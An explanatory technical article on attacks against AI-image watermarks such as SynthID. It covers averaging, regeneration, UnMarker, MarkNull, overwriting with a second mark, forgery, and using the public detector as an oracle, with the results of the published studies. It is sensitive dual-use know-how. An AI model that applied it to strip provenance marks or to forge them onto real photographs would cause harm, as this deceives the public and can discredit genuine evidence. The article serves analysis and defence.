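At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a website that checks 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. The published detection rates are for SynthID-O at that false positive rate, so they don't show how often Google's own detector makes mistakes.

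### Deployment, and the attacks Google expected

By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, Google put the number of marked items at more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), which names OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners using SynthID.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check a file (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Before then, only selected testers could use it. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site accepts pictures, video and sound, and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Apple is due to follow.

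When companies share one system, people don't have to try a separate detector for each company. But many generators don't use SynthID, so a negative result can't show that a person made the file, as Rijo (2026) warns in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

Gowal and colleagues expect attackers to try to remove marks, forge them, change the hidden message, or steal the networks and keys. They consider perfect security impossible and instead aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for outsiders, who can't see inside the networks.

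A weakness in the encoder is much harder to repair than one in the detector, because Google can improve the detector at any time but can't replace the marks on pictures that are already online.

### Averaging many marked pictures

Some watermarks add the same pattern w to every picture. An attacker who collects n marked pictures can average them. If the unmarked pictures were x₁ to xₙ, the average is

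(1/n) × Σ (xⱼ + w) = w + (1/n) × Σ xⱼ.

If a pixel's brightness has standard deviation s across unrelated pictures, then its average over n independent pictures has standard deviation s/√n, by the same reasoning as for the correlation score. Averaging therefore reduces the host noise but leaves the pattern at full strength. The attacker also has to subtract the pixel's average brightness in ordinary pictures, which can be estimated from a collection of unmarked ones.

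This is the detector's own calculation turned round. The detector knows the code and averages over the pixels of one picture. The attacker doesn't know the code and averages over many pictures at one pixel. For a mark of one grey level and s = 60, the attacker can expect this:

| Marked pictures averaged | Host noise left, in grey levels | Chips guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 51% |
| 100 | 6 | 57% |
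| 1,000 | 1.9 | 70% |
| 3,600 | 1 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 95% |

To remove the mark from a picture, the attacker subtracts the estimated pattern. Even a poor estimate contains w at full strength, so the mark's contribution to the correlation score falls to about zero. But the estimate also contains traces of the other pictures, and subtracting these damages the image, though using more pictures makes the traces fainter.

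Yang, Ci and colleagues tested this on 12 watermarks in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (NeurIPS 2024). As expected from the arithmetic, averaging only a few pictures removed the marks but visibly damaged the images. Most of the damage disappeared when they averaged more than 100 unrelated pictures, or more than 50 if they also had the unmarked versions.

Six of the watermarks (HiDDeN, RivaGAN, SSL, Stable Signature, WMAdapter and DwtDct) adapt to the picture, and their detectors remained more than 95% accurate. When each picture has a different pattern, averaging many pictures cancels the patterns along with the pictures' content.

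Averaging defeated at least five of the other six, which add much the same pattern whatever the picture shows. For DwtDctSvd and Gaussian Shading, the detector then read only 57% and 56% of the bits correctly. The AUC fell to 0.57 for RAWatermark and 0.24 for Tree-Ring. For RoSteALS, only 24% of the bits were right. (Averaging also revealed clear rings in the twelfth, RingID.)

When far fewer than half of the bits are decoded correctly, a two-sided detector could still find the reversed watermark, so the removal is not clean. For a message of 100 bits, 24% correct is more than five standard deviations below chance. The attack on Gaussian Shading instead always left visible damage, because the pattern it subtracted was so strong.

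Changing the key from picture to picture makes averaging harder. With ten keys in equal use, each pattern appears in the average at a tenth of its strength. The attacker has to multiply the average by ten to restore the pattern, which also multiplies the leftover host noise by ten. Reducing that noise to its single-key level takes 100 times as many pictures. Yang and colleagues recommend using several keys, though they report that averaging can still work on a mixed collection.

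SynthID's watermarks depend on the image, so simply averaging watermarked images should reveal little. In April 2026, someone publicly claimed that SynthID uses fixed frequencies, which would make it more vulnerable, but Google denied the claim.

### Redrawing the picture

A regeneration attack adds noise to a single picture, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner credit the method to Zhao and colleagues.

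The noise alone makes the mark only slightly harder to detect, so most of the loss comes from the cleaning. In the earlier example of a 256 by 256 picture with σ = 10 and a mark of one grey level, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 lowers z only from 25.6 to 22.9.

Suppose that the picture has a power of 199.5 at the lower half of the frequencies and 0.5 at the upper half, as in the earlier example of the Wiener attack. The added noise has a power of 25 throughout. The best linear filter keeps 199.5/224.5, or 89%, of what it receives at the low frequencies, where most of it is picture. At the high frequencies it keeps only 0.5/25.5, or 2%, because almost everything there is noise. The effect on a watermark depends on where the mark is:

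| Position of the mark | Share of its correlation score that survives |
|---|---|
| Fine detail only | 2% |
| Spread evenly over all frequencies | 45% |
| Shaped like the picture's own spectrum | 89% |

A generative model also tends to discard fine detail, though it is not a linear filter. It generates new detail in its place, so the result still looks sharp.

In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a regeneration attack on nine watermarks, and the results largely fit this pattern. After the attack, 49% of the message bits were correct for Stable Signature, no better than guessing, and 62% for RivaGAN and HiDDeN. But Gaussian Shading, which shapes the whole image through its starting noise, kept 99.7% of its bits correct. The pseudorandom code in the starting noise kept 97%, and the detector still found 78% of the Tree-Ring marks.

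Stronger versions can remove these marks too, at a cost. One that redraws the picture as if it were the next frame of a film left Gaussian Shading at 51% and Tree-Ring undetected. Its average quality score was 1.6, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary version. (The score combines several standard measures, and higher is better.)

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) conclude in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that attackers do better if they know which watermark they are facing. They base this on "Erasing the Invisible", a watermark removal contest at NeurIPS in 2024, where contestants who knew the method but not the key removed marks more effectively than those who knew neither.

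### UnMarker

Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker to remove any watermark without a generative model or access to the detector. They argue that a detector must check the same limited set of features in every picture. Individual pixels vary too much with the content to serve as those features, so a robust mark has to change how much power the picture has at different frequencies. UnMarker alters those powers as much as it can while limiting the visible damage, which it measures with a program that imitates human vision. It changes high frequencies to remove marks in fine detail and low frequencies to remove marks in broad structure.

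The preprint, *UnMarker* (2024), reports tests with 100 pictures for each of seven watermarks. The full attack also crops the picture slightly. The table shows how many marks the detectors still found for five of them, at false positive rates of 1% to 2%:

| Watermark | After cropping alone | After the attack without cropping | After the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 100% | 66% | 0% |
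| Stable Signature | 100% | 9% | 4% |
| PTW | 100% | 6% | 11% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 59% | 43% |

Neither cropping nor the changes in frequency did much alone against Tree-Ring, but together they hid 60% of the marks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) criticises UnMarker for not explaining this adequately, and suggests that such marks depend on position. If so, the detector misses them because it loses synchronisation, as with the older watermarks.

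Kassis and Hengartner count a watermark as defeated when the detector finds fewer than half of the marked pictures, because coin tosses would find half. That standard is too harsh, because coin tosses would also flag half of all genuine pictures, while these detectors flag 1% or 2%. A detector that finds 43% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 1% misses most of them, but a positive result is still strong evidence that a picture is marked.

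UnMarker is also slow, and its results vary between studies. *DeMark* (2026) reports that it takes up to five minutes per picture and noticeably reduces quality. Cao and colleagues measured more than 11 minutes, and in their tests 93% of Stable Signature's bits survived the attack, compared with 53% in the original experiments. They say they used the published settings, so the difference is hard to explain.

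SynthID is not among the seven watermarks, but the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on different systems, including SynthID.

### A second watermark on top of the first

When Cox and colleagues put five spread-spectrum marks on one photograph in succession, the detector found all five, because independent random codes barely interfere with each other. Bulychev and colleagues tested eight watermarks by putting another mark on top, and found that many trained watermarks lack this resistance to interference.

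Users of a trained watermark typically share the same encoder and detector, and only their messages differ. This is roughly like sharing one code, w, and sending each bit as +w or −w. Adding a second random message then doubles the signal where the two bits agree and cancels it where they differ. The detector's output is random for the cancelled bits, so it reads about 75% of the first message correctly. An encoder that adapts to the picture can erase more of the first message, because it can keep changing the picture until the detector reads the new bit. The detector then gets 50% of the first message's bits right, the same as chance.

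This simple model fits the results fairly well. After a second watermark of the same kind was added, 51% of the first message's bits were still read correctly for Pixel Seal, 52% for Video Seal, 59% for StegaStamp, and 75% for RoSteALS, whose pattern hardly depends on the picture.

Tree-Ring and Stable Signature can't be added to a finished picture, so Bulychev and colleagues added a different watermark on top of them. They also trained a classifier to identify the first watermark from the picture alone, and it was right for 88% of a set of photographs unlike its training pictures. When they used the classifier to choose the second watermark, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell below 5% for Pixel Seal, Video Seal and Stable Signature, to 22% for StegaStamp and to 28% for Tree-Ring. Detection was still 86% for WAM and 99% for RoSteALS, but their messages had too many wrong bits to be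 read.

The attack degraded image quality less than half as much as the strongest regeneration attacks in the comparison did. The new message was also usually readable, so the attacker could claim to own the picture.

Bulychev and colleagues did not test SynthID. Adding a second SynthID mark would be a poor way to hide a picture from SynthID's detector, because the detector checks for a mark separately from the message. Overwriting the message might conceal which company made the picture, but the detector should still report a mark.

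### MarkNull and its test on SynthID

Cao and colleagues' attack, MarkNull, uses a public diffusion model as a stand-in for the unknown generator. A diffusion model's picture remains statistically related to its starting noise. MarkNull weakens that relationship by changing a compressed version of the picture, with a penalty that keeps the picture looking close to the original. Turning the compressed version back into pixels also tends to remove watermarks in the fine detail.

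The attack left an average of 53% of the bits correct across eight watermarks, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Results for individual watermarks typically differed from 50% by about seven percentage points, with 65% of the bits correct for VINE, 42% for Gaussian Shading and 43% for SleeperMark. For a message of 100 bits, VINE's result would be three standard deviations above chance, enough to pass a test at a 1% false positive rate. The Tree-Ring detector still found 43% of its marks.

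MarkNull scored 3.9 on average for image quality, compared with 3.8 for ordinary regeneration and 3.0 for UnMarker. A faster version takes half a second per image and has nearly the same quality, but leaves slightly more of the watermarks intact.

For the test on SynthID, Cao and colleagues made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them, and asked Gemini whether they carried a mark:

| Attack | Marks removed | Quality score |
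|---|---|---|
| Regeneration by mild compression | 0 of 20 | 4.1 |
| MarkNull | 20 of 20 | 3.9 |
| Faster version of MarkNull | 20 of 20 | 3.7 |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 20 of 20 | 3.7 |
| UnMarker | 20 of 20 | 2.9 |

The first row shows that Gemini could recognise the marks when they were present. It also fits the claim by Gowal and colleagues at Google that they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration of this kind. The other results are bad for SynthID, since MarkNull removed the marks and ordinary regeneration was just as successful.

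Twenty pictures are too few for a precise success rate. An attack with an 86% success rate would still succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time, so the true rate could be that low. Gemini returns only a yes or no, so the test doesn't show how close any picture came to the detection threshold. Google may also have improved the detector since then. Cao and colleagues call theirs the first study of attacks on a commercial AI image watermark, which seems to conflict with the University of Waterloo's statement about UnMarker.

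They also propose a defence in which a program recovers a picture's starting noise, regenerates the picture from that noise, and measures how much the result differs from the picture it received. A large difference suggests that someone has tampered with the picture, even if the watermark is gone.

### Forging a mark

Forging a watermark to cause a false positive can discredit genuine pictures. For example, someone could add an AI company's watermark to a real photograph of a crime and then dismiss the photograph as a fake.

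Averaging makes forgery easy if every marked picture has the same pattern. The attacker adds the estimated pattern to an unmarked picture instead of subtracting it from a marked one. Yang and colleagues did this with Tree-Ring, and their results indicate that the detector accepted every forgery, even when the estimate came from only five pictures.

A watermark that depends on the picture is harder to copy, but an attacker who can use the real encoder doesn't need to copy it. According to Simons, Google's detector covers material edited with AI as well as material created by AI. A genuine photograph may therefore acquire a real watermark after a small AI edit, much as human-written text can after Claude has polished it.

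Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check against forgery. The provider stores a compact description, or *fingerprint*, of every picture it generates, and accepts a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. On its own, this check would be unreliable at Google's scale. Even if two unrelated pictures matched only once in a trillion comparisons, an unmarked picture would have about a 16% chance of matching one of 180 billion fingerprints. Requiring both a mark and a matching fingerprint can only reduce false positives, but storing so many fingerprints is expensive.

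### What a public detector gives an attacker

Kassis and Hengartner assumed that attackers could not use the detector, because companies were then restricting access to it. Attackers can now use Google's detector through the company's website. The European code of practice normally requires free public detectors for images, so other companies will probably offer them too.

As with text, the simplest benefit of a detector to an attacker is that it shows whether a removal attempt has worked. Suppose a method removes the mark on 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries up to ten times, stopping when the detector finds no mark, will succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A forger can likewise keep trying until the detector finds a mark.

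More ambitious attacks need more answers from the detector. The sensitivity attack of the 1990s takes thousands of queries because it measures a fixed code one chip at a time. An attacker might also use the answers to train a copy of the detector, then attack the copy in private.

According to Rijo, Google doesn't allow bulk queries, and it keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours after deleting the upload. The ban should hinder attacks that need thousands of queries, and the signature might help Google spot repeated uploads of similar pictures. Neither is likely to stop someone who needs only ten queries and can spread them over several days or accounts.

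An attacker would still get some feedback if the detector were private. Bulychev and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a classifier like theirs to judge roughly whether a mark is gone. Their classifier is much less reliable than the real detector, since it mistook about a third of unmarked photographs for marked ones. Training such a classifier also requires pictures that carry the watermark, which anyone with access to Google's image generators can now make for SynthID.
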